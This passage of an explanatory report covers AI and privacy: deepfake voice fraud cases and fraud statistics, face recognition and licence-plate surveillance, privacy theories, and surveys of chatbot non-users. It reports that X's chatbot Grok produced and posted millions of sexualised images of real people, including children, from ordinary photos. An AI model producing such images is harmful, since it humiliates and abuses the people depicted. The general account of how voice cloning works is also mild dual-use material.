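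Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can also use AI more freely than defenders can. A hospital must make sure that an automatic repair won't shut down its scanners, while a thief has little reason to care if his software crashes them. This favours attackers for now, but the advantage need not last if organisations learn to install fixes safely and quickly. It is therefore plausible that AI will make software more secure on balance in the long run, but this is still unproven.

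Even software with no security flaws would leave the other dangers in place. Someone can identify a forum user from her posts without breaking into anything, and an agent that emails a medical record to the wrong person is using access that its owner gave it. AI could therefore make break-ins rarer and still leave people with less control over who knows what about them.

### Encryption

Much of the encryption that protects people's data depends on mathematical problems that today's computers can't solve in a useful amount of time, but that a large quantum computer could. NIST has therefore published standards for "post-quantum" encryption, which should resist attacks from both, and organisations are gradually adopting them.

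In November 2026 Anthropic released AI-generated results about the mathematics behind some of these new standards, including a new method of attack. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack falls far short of breaking them. It would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. But it shows that making these systems larger would add less protection against quantum computers than experts had believed, and the panel expects others to improve the attack. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for a different family of post-quantum systems.

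NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it "remains confident" in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them much faster. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US security agencies had said the day before that AI companies' discoveries also affect some encryption already in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Faster adoption matters because a thief can copy encrypted data now and keep it until a way to read it exists. A record of someone's HIV status or genetic test could still do harm in 20 years, when a card number stolen today will be useless.

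Broken encryption is one of the less likely ways for a chatbot user's secrets to be exposed today. Anyone who found DeepSeek's open database, for example, could read the chats in it without breaking any encryption.

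## Records of deepfake fraud and AI surveillance

Some AI harms don't require anyone to break into a system, because the data is already accessible. A woman's holiday video contains her face and voice, her car's number plate is visible on the road, and her neighbour's doorbell camera records when she goes out. AI has made this kind of data more useful to people who want to impersonate or find her.

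### How fraudsters make a convincing fake

Developers train a voice-cloning program on recordings of many speakers until it can read any text aloud in a natural voice. Because the program has already learned how people speak in general, a user can supply a short sample of one person's speech and type the words that person should appear to say. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 Americans from two recordings each, using a commercial service that cost as little as $5 a month. In January 2024, a magician used the same service to make a fake recording of President Biden telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote, for which a political consultant had paid him $150.

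A familiar voice is more persuasive if the caller also knows things a stranger shouldn't. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, criminals who pose as police or bank staff often research their victims first, partly using information from earlier scams and data breaches. Even a leak of names and email addresses can therefore make a later call sound genuine.

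### A company in Hong Kong and a family in Arizona

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had made the deepfakes from publicly available footage. Arup said nobody had compromised its internal systems.

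Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, told a US Senate hearing in June 2023 about a call she had received. She heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter sobbing, and then a man said he had kidnapped the girl. He demanded $1 million, then lowered it to $50,000. DeStefano's husband soon found their daughter safe, and DeStefano paid nothing. The girl had no public social media accounts with her voice on them, but she had given a few interviews about school and sport.

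The Arup case is stronger evidence than the DeStefano case because police investigated it and the company confirmed it. Nobody has publicly established how DeStefano's callers produced the voice. Fraudsters were pretending to be relatives in trouble long before voice cloning existed, and a terrified parent might mistake a stranger's sobs for her child's. Journalists reported both cases because they were extraordinary, so they don't show how often such scams happen.

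### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, is the first to count those involving AI separately. Of just over a million complaints in 2025, 22,364 (about 2%) were "AI related". They accounted for $893 million (about 4%) of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
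| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Fake business emails and payment requests | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breaches | $19 million | $1.31 billion | 1.4% |
| Employment fraud | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
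| Identity theft | $2 million | $186 million | 0.9% |

The label means only that the complaint refers to AI. It misses victims who never suspected that a voice was fake, and it may include people who wrongly guessed that one was. It could also cover investors whom a fraudster promised big profits from "AI trading", even if the fraudster used no AI.

The FBI puts total losses from investment fraud at $8.65 billion and argues that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap between that total and the $632 million linked to AI doesn't prove it, since many of the other scams may have involved no AI. One year of figures is also not enough to tell whether AI-related fraud is rising.

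The FBI reports losses of just over $5 million from scams like the one DeStefano described, a tiny fraction of the total. The true figure is probably higher, because some victims are too ashamed to report the crime. Still, the typical AI-related loss in these figures comes from a fraudulent investment rather than a call in a relative's cloned voice. People aged 60 and over lose the most, with 39% of the reported AI-related losses but 14% of the complaints.

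Britain has no equivalent figure. UK Finance sorts payments that victims were tricked into making into eight types of scam, none of them defined by the use of AI. It counts only cases in which someone lost money, so it would leave out a family that recognised a cloned voice as fake. One person with two defrauded accounts counts as two cases.

British losses to callers posing as police or bank staff fell from £137 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, the lowest on record. This is rough evidence against the fear that fakes are overwhelming people's defences, since losses should have risen if cloned voices had made impersonation much more effective. Losses to fraudsters posing as a company's boss also roughly halved in a year, to £5.6 million. UK Finance thinks publicity campaigns and warnings during payment probably explain the fall in police and bank impersonation.

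By contrast, losses to investment scams rose 40% to a record £221.5 million. AI may have contributed, for example through fake videos of celebrities recommending a fund. However, some of the losses came from frauds that began years earlier, because victims can take a long time to realise what has happened. According to the UK Finance (2026) press release, criminals are using advances such as AI to drive the surge in this kind of fraud. The report's data can't confirm that, because the banks did not record whether a fraudster used AI.

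### Whether people can hear a fake

Barrington and colleagues tested the clones on 604 people. In the first experiment, 304 of them judged whether pairs of clips came from the same person, without being told that some voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 11% for two real people with similar voices, so the clones had captured what made each voice recognisable.

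The other 300 listeners knew that some of the clips were AI-generated and had to pick them out. They correctly identified 60.8% of the fakes and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would have given 50%. This accuracy would be of little use on the telephone. A person with the same accuracy who answered 1,000 calls, ten of them fake, would catch about six of the fakes but also mistake about 320 genuine callers for fakes.

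The test may have been harder than a real call in some ways and easier in others. The listeners didn't know the speakers, and a mother may notice something wrong with her daughter's voice that a stranger would miss. The clips also averaged about five seconds, and listeners did better with longer ones. But the listeners were calm and had been told to listen for fakes, while DeStefano believed her child was in danger.

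Results from other experiments vary widely. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) puts accuracy at 60% to 80% in a large share of earlier studies, and notes that training can help but a background in computing does not. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, found only 37.5% accuracy with scripts from imitation scam calls, which is worse than guessing. But they tested just 22 people on 16 clips, with two human speakers and two stock AI voices, so the result may depend heavily on those four voices. Participants were often fairly confident when they were wrong. They took pauses and "ums" as signs of a human speaker, though the AI voices had them too.

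Checking through another channel is a better way to detect a fake call than listening to the voice. The Arup employee discovered the fraud by contacting head office, and DeStefano discovered it when her husband reached their daughter.

In an Alan Turing Institute study published in 2024, about 90% of the 1,403 people surveyed in the UK were very or somewhat concerned about deepfakes, and 15% said they had come across a harmful one. In a 2025 Pew survey, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or AI had made a picture, video or text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could, and the voice experiments suggest they are right to doubt it.

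### Grok and sexual deepfakes

Image generators can also turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude. The body is fake, so the picture reveals nothing private about the person, but it can humiliate them as badly as a real nude photo would.

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress people in photos. The requests multiplied after Elon Musk posted an AI-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted the resulting images publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. Some of the women in the images were celebrities, but others seemed to be everyday users of X. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes the source material as "ordinary photos posted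 online".

Two groups estimated how many of these images were sexual. Journalists at the New York Times used AI models to detect women and sexual content in 525,000 of them, checked a selection by hand, and cautiously estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That implies about three million in all. CCDH included men and children and counted swimwear as revealing clothing, so its higher figure does not contradict the newspaper's.

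CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000 over 11 days. Because the estimate rests on only 101 images, sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

On 8 January, X limited image-making through Grok's public account to paying users. The following week, it said the account would no longer show real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues noted that users could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website. Researchers could count the pictures on X because they were public, but nobody outside the company can count the private ones or those that people make with software on their own computers.

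In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an inquiry in January that was still running in mid-October (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In the European Union, a ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) doubts that new rules will solve the problem when regulators have yet to enforce the old ones. She found that X had filed three annual reports on the risks of its service, none of which assessed Grok.

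### How AI changes surveillance

AI removes most of the work of following someone through camera footage. Without it, a person has to watch the recordings, and a detective looking for one man in a day's footage from 100 cameras would have 2,400 hours to get through.

Face recognition software converts a photo of a face into a list of numbers, and two photos of the same person usually produce similar lists. To identify a stranger, the software compares the list from their photo with the lists for everyone in a database and returns the closest matches. The user sets how close a match must be. A stricter setting produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people it should find.

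A larger database also produces more false matches. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. It would almost never produce a false match when comparing a passer-by with a list of 1,000 wanted people, but it would produce about 200 on average when searching 200 million photos. Whoever runs the search must then choose among people who look alike, and the real culprit may not be in the database.

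Other software can search footage for a red pickup truck or a brown dog. The results reveal more when an agency combines databases. A single licence-plate sighting shows only that a car was on a certain street at 8.15, but an agency that combines it with a year of other sightings and the vehicle register can learn where the owner worships or whose house she stays at overnight.

### Face recognition in Detroit, London and immigration enforcement

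In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry image from the shop's security camera to his old driving licence photo. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a set of photos. Police held him for about 30 hours, though he had nothing to do with the theft. In 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to stop making arrests based on a face match alone.

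The contractor's choice wasn't independent evidence. If the software finds an innocent man because he resembles the thief, a person who compares him with the same blurry image is likely to make the same mistake. By January 2025 the Washington Post had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after a false match. Eight is a minimum, because many police forces don't disclose when they have used face recognition, and a suspect who never learns of it can't challenge it. Nobody knows the total number of searches, so the eight cases aren't enough to calculate an error rate.

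London's Metropolitan Police uses facial recognition differently, scanning passers-by from marked vans and comparing them with a list of wanted people. In the year to September 2025, it scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and recorded ten false alerts. The force puts its error rate at 0.0003% of all faces scanned. The share of alerts that were wrong, which matters more to someone the police have stopped, is about 1% at most, which is still low. The force had good photos to compare and a short list. In Detroit, by contrast, the police chief said in 2020 that his department's software, used alone, would fail to identify the suspect 95% to 97% of the time.

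Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged by the Metropolitan Police's face recognition system in London were Black. Ten cases are too few to prove bias, but NIST found in 2019 that many face recognition programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The Metropolitan Police argues that the system takes dangerous people off the streets, and more than a quarter of the arrests were for offences involving violence against women and girls. The figures don't show how many of the people arrested would have been caught without it.

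US immigration officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they stop. According to internal government documents obtained by 404 Media, the app compares a face with about 200 million images, officers do not give people the chance to refuse, and the government can keep the photos for 15 years, even those of US citizens. In January 2026, 404 Media reported on court testimony that officers had scanned a woman twice and the app had given two different names, both wrong. The government presents the app as a quick way to confirm who someone is, but it has published no error rate for the app's use on the street.

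### Licence plates and lost dogs

Flock Safety, an American company, sells cameras that read the number plates of passing cars, and many of its police customers let other forces search their records. In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Records that campaigners later obtained showed that his deputies had opened a "death investigation" and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her, but they could not.

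Flock says its cameras help solve about 10% of reported crime in the United States. That figure comes from the company's own study, and an academic who worked on it has since expressed doubts about it. Police have many examples of finding stolen cars and missing people through the cameras. Like the Texas search, these examples show what the network can do, but not how often it does it.

The dispute that most Americans are likely to have noticed was over Search Party, a feature that Amazon's camera company Ring advertised during the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026. Search Party looks for a lost dog by running AI on footage from outdoor cameras nearby. Ring had switched the feature on by default for eligible cameras. If the software finds a likely match, the camera's owner decides whether to share the video. Ring said the feature was reuniting more than one dog a day with its owner.

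Many viewers asked what would stop Ring from searching for people in the same way. Ring said Search Party could not do this, but the company already sold a separate feature that recognises familiar faces. 404 Media then published an email in which Ring's founder told staff that the technology was "first for finding dogs" and that he could imagine ridding neighbourhoods of crime. Four days after the advertisement, Ring and Flock cancelled a planned partnership that would have made it easier for police to ask camera owners for footage. Ring said it had never sent any customer's video to Flock.

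Americans are less hostile to police face recognition than the reaction to Ring might suggest. In a Pew survey from November 2021, 46% thought its widespread use by police would be good for society, 27% thought it would be bad and 27% were unsure. About seven in ten thought police would probably or definitely be able to track everyone's location at all times, and an even larger share thought police would find more missing people, so many must have expected both. The survey is five years old and predates both Mobile Fortify and the argument over Ring, so opinion may have changed.

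### Stolen data or data already exposed

Few of these cases began with a failure of information security in the strict sense. The fraudsters who targeted Arup used public footage, Grok users started from photos that people had posted, and Michigan police were allowed to search driving licence photos. The Texas deputies had permission to use the plate network. The harm came from how people used information they could already access, so these are mainly problems of privacy, fraud or abuse.

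The FBI's figures show a similar pattern. The FBI gives a crime type for 13,496 of the AI-related complaints, and only 1,264 of those, about 9%, were data breaches of any kind. Victims may not know that a scam relied on details from an earlier breach, so stolen data could have played some part in a much larger share.

Criminals can also use deepfakes to break into private systems. The FBI describes applicants who disguise their voices in online job interviews, apparently to gain access to an employer's private network. Someone who gains access this way may be able to copy every customer's records. Cloned voices could also defeat banks' voice recognition, but this has not shown up in British losses. Losses from telephone banking fraud fell to a record low of £7.9 million in 2025, partly because fewer people bank by phone, and UK Finance still considers voice recognition an effective defence.

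Surveillance systems create new stores of data that people can misuse or steal. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Ring of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, and said one employee had viewed thousands of recordings of women in their bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. A police chief in Kansas used Flock's cameras more than 200 times to track his former girlfriend and her new partner. He had a valid login but no legitimate reason to search for them, so this was a security failure as well as an invasion of privacy.

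Ordinary people have little reason to distinguish between these categories. Someone who has seen what Grok did with strangers' photos may well feel that her own are less safe, even though nobody has taken them. Pew's survey began about a month after X restricted Grok and five days after Ring dropped its plans with Flock, so the news may have led some people to answer "less secure".

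## Theories of how privacy concern affects the use of technology

People who expect AI to make their data less secure may stop using chatbots, use them more carefully, or change nothing. Researchers have several theories about when people do each. Most come from work on online shopping and social media, so applying them to AI extends them beyond the evidence they were built on.

### The privacy calculus

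According to the privacy calculus theory, people weigh a loss of privacy against what they get in return. Culnan and Armstrong applied this reasoning to customers whose details companies wanted for profiling in *Information Privacy Concerns, Procedural Fairness, and Impersonal Trust* (1999). Dinev and Hart tested a fuller version on 369 people in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions* (2006). They found that privacy concerns made people less willing to buy online, but that trust in the internet and interest in what it offered could outweigh the perceived risk. They measured people's intentions, which may differ from their behavior.

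In its simplest form, the theory predicts that a person will use a tool if B > p × L, where B is the benefit to her, p is the probability she assigns to harm, and L is what she would lose if the harm happened.

Suppose Nadia, a caterer, uses a chatbot to write quotes for customers and thinks it saves her $400 worth of work a year. She also thinks her messages have a 60% chance of leaking during the year, and that a leak would cost her $300 in time and embarrassment. Her expected loss is 0.6 × $300 = $180, which is less than $400. It is therefore rational for her to use the chatbot, even though she thinks a leak is more likely than not and would probably tell Pew that AI makes her information less secure.

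She might refuse to use the same chatbot for advice about her drinking. She could ask a doctor instead, so the chatbot's answer might be worth only $50 to her, but she could lose $20,000 in contracts if her customers found out. Even if she put the chance of that at 1%, the expected loss would be $200, so she wouldn't ask the chatbot. The theory therefore predicts that many people will use AI for some purposes and avoid it for others, as the Duke interviewees did when they felt anxious about legal or confidential work.

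Strictly, p should be the *extra* probability of harm from using the tool. If Nadia thinks the same details have a 50% chance of leaking from another company anyway, the chatbot adds only ten percentage points, and its expected cost falls from $180 to $30. This is one reason why answers to Pew's question may be a poor guide to who uses chatbots, since giving up ChatGPT would not stop a fraudster from cloning someone's voice.

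The formula also implies that worry changes the decision only for people whose benefit and expected loss are fairly close. Someone who has no use for a chatbot will avoid it however safe it is, and someone who depends on one at work may keep using it even if their worry doubles. The theory is therefore compatible with a weak link between concern and use across a whole population.

The privacy calculus is weak because hardly anyone can know the probability of harm (p) or the size of the loss (L). Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, points out that harm often comes from combining pieces of data that are harmless on their own, and that even experts can't fully predict it. He thinks people mostly make snap judgements based on whatever is on their minds. The theory is also hard to disprove if researchers infer the benefits and losses from people's choices, because they can then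 explain any choice by assuming that the benefit was large enough. To test it, they have to measure or set the benefit and the risk before people choose.

### The privacy paradox and Solove's reply

Early studies of online shopping seemed to show that people's privacy concerns had little to do with their behaviour. In 2000, Sarah Spiekermann and colleagues had people shop in an online store where an animated sales assistant asked them questions, many of them personal and irrelevant to the purchase. Participants had to sign an agreement that let the researchers sell their data to an anonymous buyer. Most, including many who had said they cared about privacy, still revealed enough in one session for someone to build a fairly detailed profile of them.

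Susan Barnes popularised the term "privacy paradox" in a 2006 article. A year later, Patricia Norberg and colleagues were among the first to test for one, by comparing how much personal information people intended to disclose with how much they actually disclosed. Other researchers have mostly used the term for a gap between concern and behaviour. Someone who is concerned about a form, but intends to fill it in and does, shows a gap between concern and behaviour but not between intention and behaviour.

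In one well-known German experiment, people could buy a DVD from two online shops. One charged a euro less but asked for the buyer's monthly income and full date of birth, while the other asked for a favourite colour and year of birth. Three-quarters of the participants had said they had a very strong interest in data protection, yet nearly all bought from the cheaper shop.

According to Solove, commentators usually draw one of two conclusions from such results. Some think behaviour reveals what people really value, so people must not care much about privacy and need less regulation to protect it. Others think biases, manipulation and inconvenient settings distort behaviour, so it doesn't reflect what people want. A common version of the second view is that people give in to an immediate reward and neglect a harm that may come years later.

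Solove rejects both conclusions because he thinks there is no paradox to explain. When people choose whether to give particular data to a particular recipient, they judge how risky that is, whereas their general attitude is about how much privacy matters. The DVD buyers gave their income to a shop that had to obey European data protection law, and they may have thought it would do them no harm, though they might have refused to give the same figure to their neighbours.

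He also cites a study by Zeynep Tufekci of people's social media profiles. Many participants listed their religion, politics and sexual orientation, but they were more guarded about phone numbers and addresses, which are usually considered less sensitive. The odds of giving a phone number were three times as high for men as for women. This difference is hard to explain by how sensitive the information is, but it would make sense if women were trying to avoid unwanted calls.

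If Solove is right, researchers should find a closer link when they ask about a specific worry and the matching behaviour. *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media* (Wang, Dienlin and Metzger, 2026) reviews evidence that they do. In a 2017 analysis that pooled earlier studies, privacy concern was not associated with whether people used social media, but it was associated with how much they shared and whether they protected themselves. If the same pattern holds for AI, privacy concern will affect what people type into a chatbot more than whether they use one.

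Wang and colleagues also surveyed 1,398 American social media users. People who worried more about other users did more to protect themselves from them, and the same was true for companies and governments. However, participants reported their own behaviour, and people who have just said they are worried may overstate how careful they are. The survey also measured worry and precautions at the same time, so it can't show that worry caused the precautions.

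Solove's argument shows that people who say one thing and do another may not be contradicting themselves. It is less useful for predicting behaviour, because if every choice depends on its context and on what someone happens to be thinking about, almost any behaviour would fit. It also does not cover people who ignore a specific worry, such as a man who thinks that staff will read his chats and hates the idea, but still tells the chatbot about his marriage.

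### Digital resignation

*The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) describes people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. It calls this condition "digital resignation", describes it as a rational response to surveillance, and argues that companies' routine practices encourage it.

Resignation can be rational because protecting one's privacy takes a lot of work and each step achieves little. Solove cites an estimate that reading every relevant privacy notice would take a person about 201 hours a year. If 50 organisations hold a woman's address and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it this year, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 63.6%. If she closes her chatbot account and the company deletes her address, she loses a useful tool and the chance falls only to 62.8%, because 49 organisations still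 hold the address.

This reasoning works for an address, which many organisations already have, but not for a secret. If the woman has told nobody about her affair, keeping it from the chatbot removes the risk that the chatbot company will leak it. People who are resigned about everything, like the interviewee who assumed companies sell all information, may therefore be giving up protection they could still have.

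If many users are resigned, a company can't treat people's use of its chatbot as evidence that they accept its data practices. Its usage figures don't distinguish users who don't mind the company training on their chats from those who hate it but see no alternative. An easy way to opt out would distinguish them, but only if resigned users believed it worked and so used it. The man with no faith in "toggle switches" might leave the setting alone, and the company could wrongly conclude that he was content.

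In the social media survey by Wang and colleagues, the link between concern and protective behaviour was stronger among people who were more cynical about privacy. The researchers had predicted a weaker link, which would make sense if people who think protection is futile do little about their concern. Perhaps some people became cynical because they had tried hard to protect themselves and found it exhausting. People can believe that protecting their privacy is mostly hopeless and still try, so cynical remarks in an interview are not enough to show that someone has stopped trying.

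### Contextual integrity

The theories above all treat privacy as something a person has more or less of. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed that privacy depends instead on whether information moves in a way that fits the setting it came from. Each setting has norms about what information is appropriate there and who may pass it on to whom. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a doctor who may describe a patient's symptoms to a colleague to help with a diagnosis, but should leave out the patient's name.

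*A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) describes a flow of information by the people involved (the subject, the sender and the recipient), the type of information, and the conditions under which it moves, called transmission principles. A change in any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Patients accept that a doctor may share their records with a specialist, but most would be shocked if the doctor sold the records to a marketing company.

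Suppose the bus driver whose blood-pressure tablets made him dizzy had put his question to three different recipients:

- **His doctor.** The driver expects confidentiality, and he accepts that a heart specialist may see his notes. Medical training, professional codes and the law support that expectation. It would be a clear violation if the doctor told the bus company without permission or a legal duty to do so.
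- **A search engine.** He types a few words and expects a list of pages. He may know that the search company keeps a record and shows him ads, but he is less likely to know which other firms learn that he visited a page about his tablets. Someone who accepts the ads may still object to those firms.
- **A chatbot.** He explains his symptoms, his job and his fear of losing it, much as he would to the doctor. But the recipient is a company whose terms may let it train on his message or choose ads with it, and people have not had long to form norms about that.

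Nissenbaum would start from the established norms of the activity, which for the driver's question are those of healthcare, because she doesn't think being online is a separate setting with one set of rules. Some users appear to reason the same way. A third of the people in one of the Duke studies wrongly believed health privacy law protected what they told a chatbot about their mental health, perhaps because the conversation felt medical.

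If this theory is right, a single score for "privacy concern" is a poor measure. The driver might be happy for the chatbot company to store his question so that he can return to it, uneasy about a reviewer reading it, and furious if his employer saw it. If he rates his concern at six out of ten, the score doesn't show which of these he means and won't predict what he types.

*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, acknowledges that contextual integrity may now be the dominant theory among scholars of law and computer science who work on privacy policy. But Nissenbaum designed it to judge whether a practice is right, so using it to predict behaviour requires assuming that people notice when a flow of information violates a norm, and that they avoid it. Chatbot users also may not draw the distinctions that the theory leads one to expect. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based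 Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that varying who received people's chats made no detectable difference to how appropriate participants found the sharing, although consent and anonymity did.

Technology can also change norms. If enough companies use health questions to choose ads, a flow that would shock people today may seem normal in ten years. People would then object less in surveys, even if the practice did as much harm as before.

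### When nobody knows the probability

The formula B > p × L requires a value for p, but no AI company tells users how likely their chats are to leak. Economists call a situation *risk* when people know the probability of a bad outcome, and *ambiguity* when they know it could happen but not how likely it is.

Imagine two jars of 100 balls. The first has 30 black balls. The second has somewhere between 10 and 50, with every number equally likely. A player draws one ball and loses $100 if it is black. The chance of losing with the second jar is the average of the possible values, (10% + 50%) / 2 = 30%, exactly the same as with the first. More formally, for a probability spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5, the mean is

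(1 / 0.4) × ∫ p dp from 0.1 to 0.5 = (1 / 0.4) × (0.25 − 0.01) / 2 = 0.3.

The expected loss is therefore $30 with either jar, and a person who follows the privacy calculus should not care which one she gets. But many people prefer the jar with the known odds, a preference economists call ambiguity aversion. One way to model this is to give extra weight to the worst case. Someone who puts three-quarters of the weight on 50% and one-quarter on 10% will act as if the chance were 40%. If a chatbot is worth $35 to her and a leak would cost her $100, she will use it when she knows the risk is 30%, but not when she knows only that it is between 10% and 50%.

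Some people may avoid the second jar because they are pessimistic about p, not because they are averse to ambiguity. The two means are equal only if the person weights the range evenly, and someone might instead suspect that the true figure is close to 50% because companies tend to play down bad news.

In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, argues that people give a vague future harm less weight than a clear one. Adjusting privacy settings is a definite nuisance now, while the misuse of data is hard to picture and may never happen, so people disclose more than they would if they understood the danger. On this account, they are responding sensibly to a lack of information rather than giving in to temptation.

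Cofone tested this on 357 Americans. They could take a $7 Starbucks voucher and let a website publish their name and favourite coffee, or take a $5 voucher and keep that information private. They could choose at once or wait a week for more details about the website, and all the vouchers arrived at the same time. Waiting cost one group $1, and choosing at once cost another group $1. Cofone reasoned that people who feared temptation would pay to commit to privacy at once, while people who were unsure of the risk would pay to wait.

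Slightly more people paid to wait (14.4%) than paid to commit themselves to privacy (10%), but with groups of about 120, that gap could easily be due to chance. Cofone puts more weight on the finding that the share who waited rose from 22% to 61% when choosing at once cost $1. However, those people got a bigger voucher by waiting, so many may have done it for the dollar. Another 29% of that group took the reduced voucher without privacy straight away, which gained them nothing except not having to deal with a second email. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that uncertainty explains why people disclose so much.

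Research on ambiguity and privacy has produced mixed results. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) found that people were less willing to use an AI tool when the threat of a leak was ambiguous, but not when it was known. The paper also cites two earlier studies with contrary results. In one, people placed a lower value on their information when they were unsure who would receive it and why. In the other, people preferred not to know how likely a privacy violation was when they could lose something from it.

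The disagreement matters to companies deciding whether to report accurately how often they leak personal data. Publishing the rate might attract users if ambiguity deters people, even if the rate is not especially low, but it might drive users away if vagueness makes a danger easier to ignore.

### Where people's expectations come from

People who can't calculate a probability may judge it by how easily examples come to mind, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the availability heuristic. A mother who has just heard about the fake kidnapping call in Arizona may think such calls are common, although they account for a tiny share of reported fraud. She has no similar example to recall when a company quietly keeps chats for five years.

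Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 2.5 million Reddit posts about ChatGPT, which found that users became more aware of privacy after reported security incidents and some feature launches. People who post about ChatGPT are not typical of the public, and the news may have given them good reason to worry. But availability, or how easily examples come to mind, could also raise concern when the danger has not changed. TeachPrivacy's *Privacy Paradox* describes an experiment in which students who received strong promises of confidentiality revealed less about themselves than other students, possibly because the promises reminded them that there was something to fear.

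Trust is another substitute for calculation. Nissenbaum points out that few patients understand the risks on a surgical consent form, and that they sign because of their "faith in the system", which includes doctors' long training, licences and the checks on their work. Chatbot users have no comparable system to rely on, so they may judge by the company's size or popularity, as several of the Duke interviewees did. In the formula, trust lowers p. It can do so without any evidence about security, so people may confide more in a trusted company with poor security than in a safer one they have never heard of.

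### Predictions that would tell the theories apart

More than one of these theories can be true of the same person. Nadia might weigh up the risks when she writes quotes, feel resigned about her address, and apply medical privacy norms when she asks about her drinking. Nearly all the theories allow worried people to keep using AI, so usage figures can't show which theories apply. To find out, researchers need to change one thing at a time, or ask about specific worries and acts.

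| Theory | Prediction about AI use | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy calculus | People use AI less if its benefit falls, or if the added risk or possible loss rises | Clear changes in benefit or risk make no difference |
| Privacy paradox | Even people with a specific worry do little about it | People avoid the particular practices that worry them |
| Solove's reply | General concern predicts little, but concern about a particular use of data predicts behaviour in that setting | Specific concern predicts behaviour no better than general concern |
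| Digital resignation | Worried people keep using AI, but accept an easy protection if they believe it works | They ignore a protection that they find easy and believe in |
| Contextual integrity | People share the same message with some recipients, or on some terms, but not others | Only the sensitivity of the message matters |
| Ambiguity aversion | More people avoid AI when the chance of a leak is 10% to 50% than when it is a known 30% | The range deters no more people than the known figure |
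| Cofone's account of uncertainty | People disclose more when the harm is vague, and less once they understand it | A vague harm deters more people than an equally serious one that they understand |

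## Surveys comparing people who use AI with people who do not

In the February 2026 survey that produced the 71% figure, Pew also asked the 51% of US adults who never use chatbots whether each of five possible reasons was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason they don't. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of these non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason and 54% gave concern about how their personal information will be used. Distrust of chatbots' accuracy was a major reason for 45%, not knowing how to use them for 29%, and concern about what others would think for 3%. When minor reasons are included, 83% cited lack of interest and 79% cited concern about their personal information.

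About 28% of US adults do not use chatbots and call privacy a major reason (54% of the 51% who do not use them). Among all non-users, 67% think they are unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who say "not at all" likely. Only 21% of non-users, or about 11% of all adults, think they are at least somewhat likely to use one.

### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

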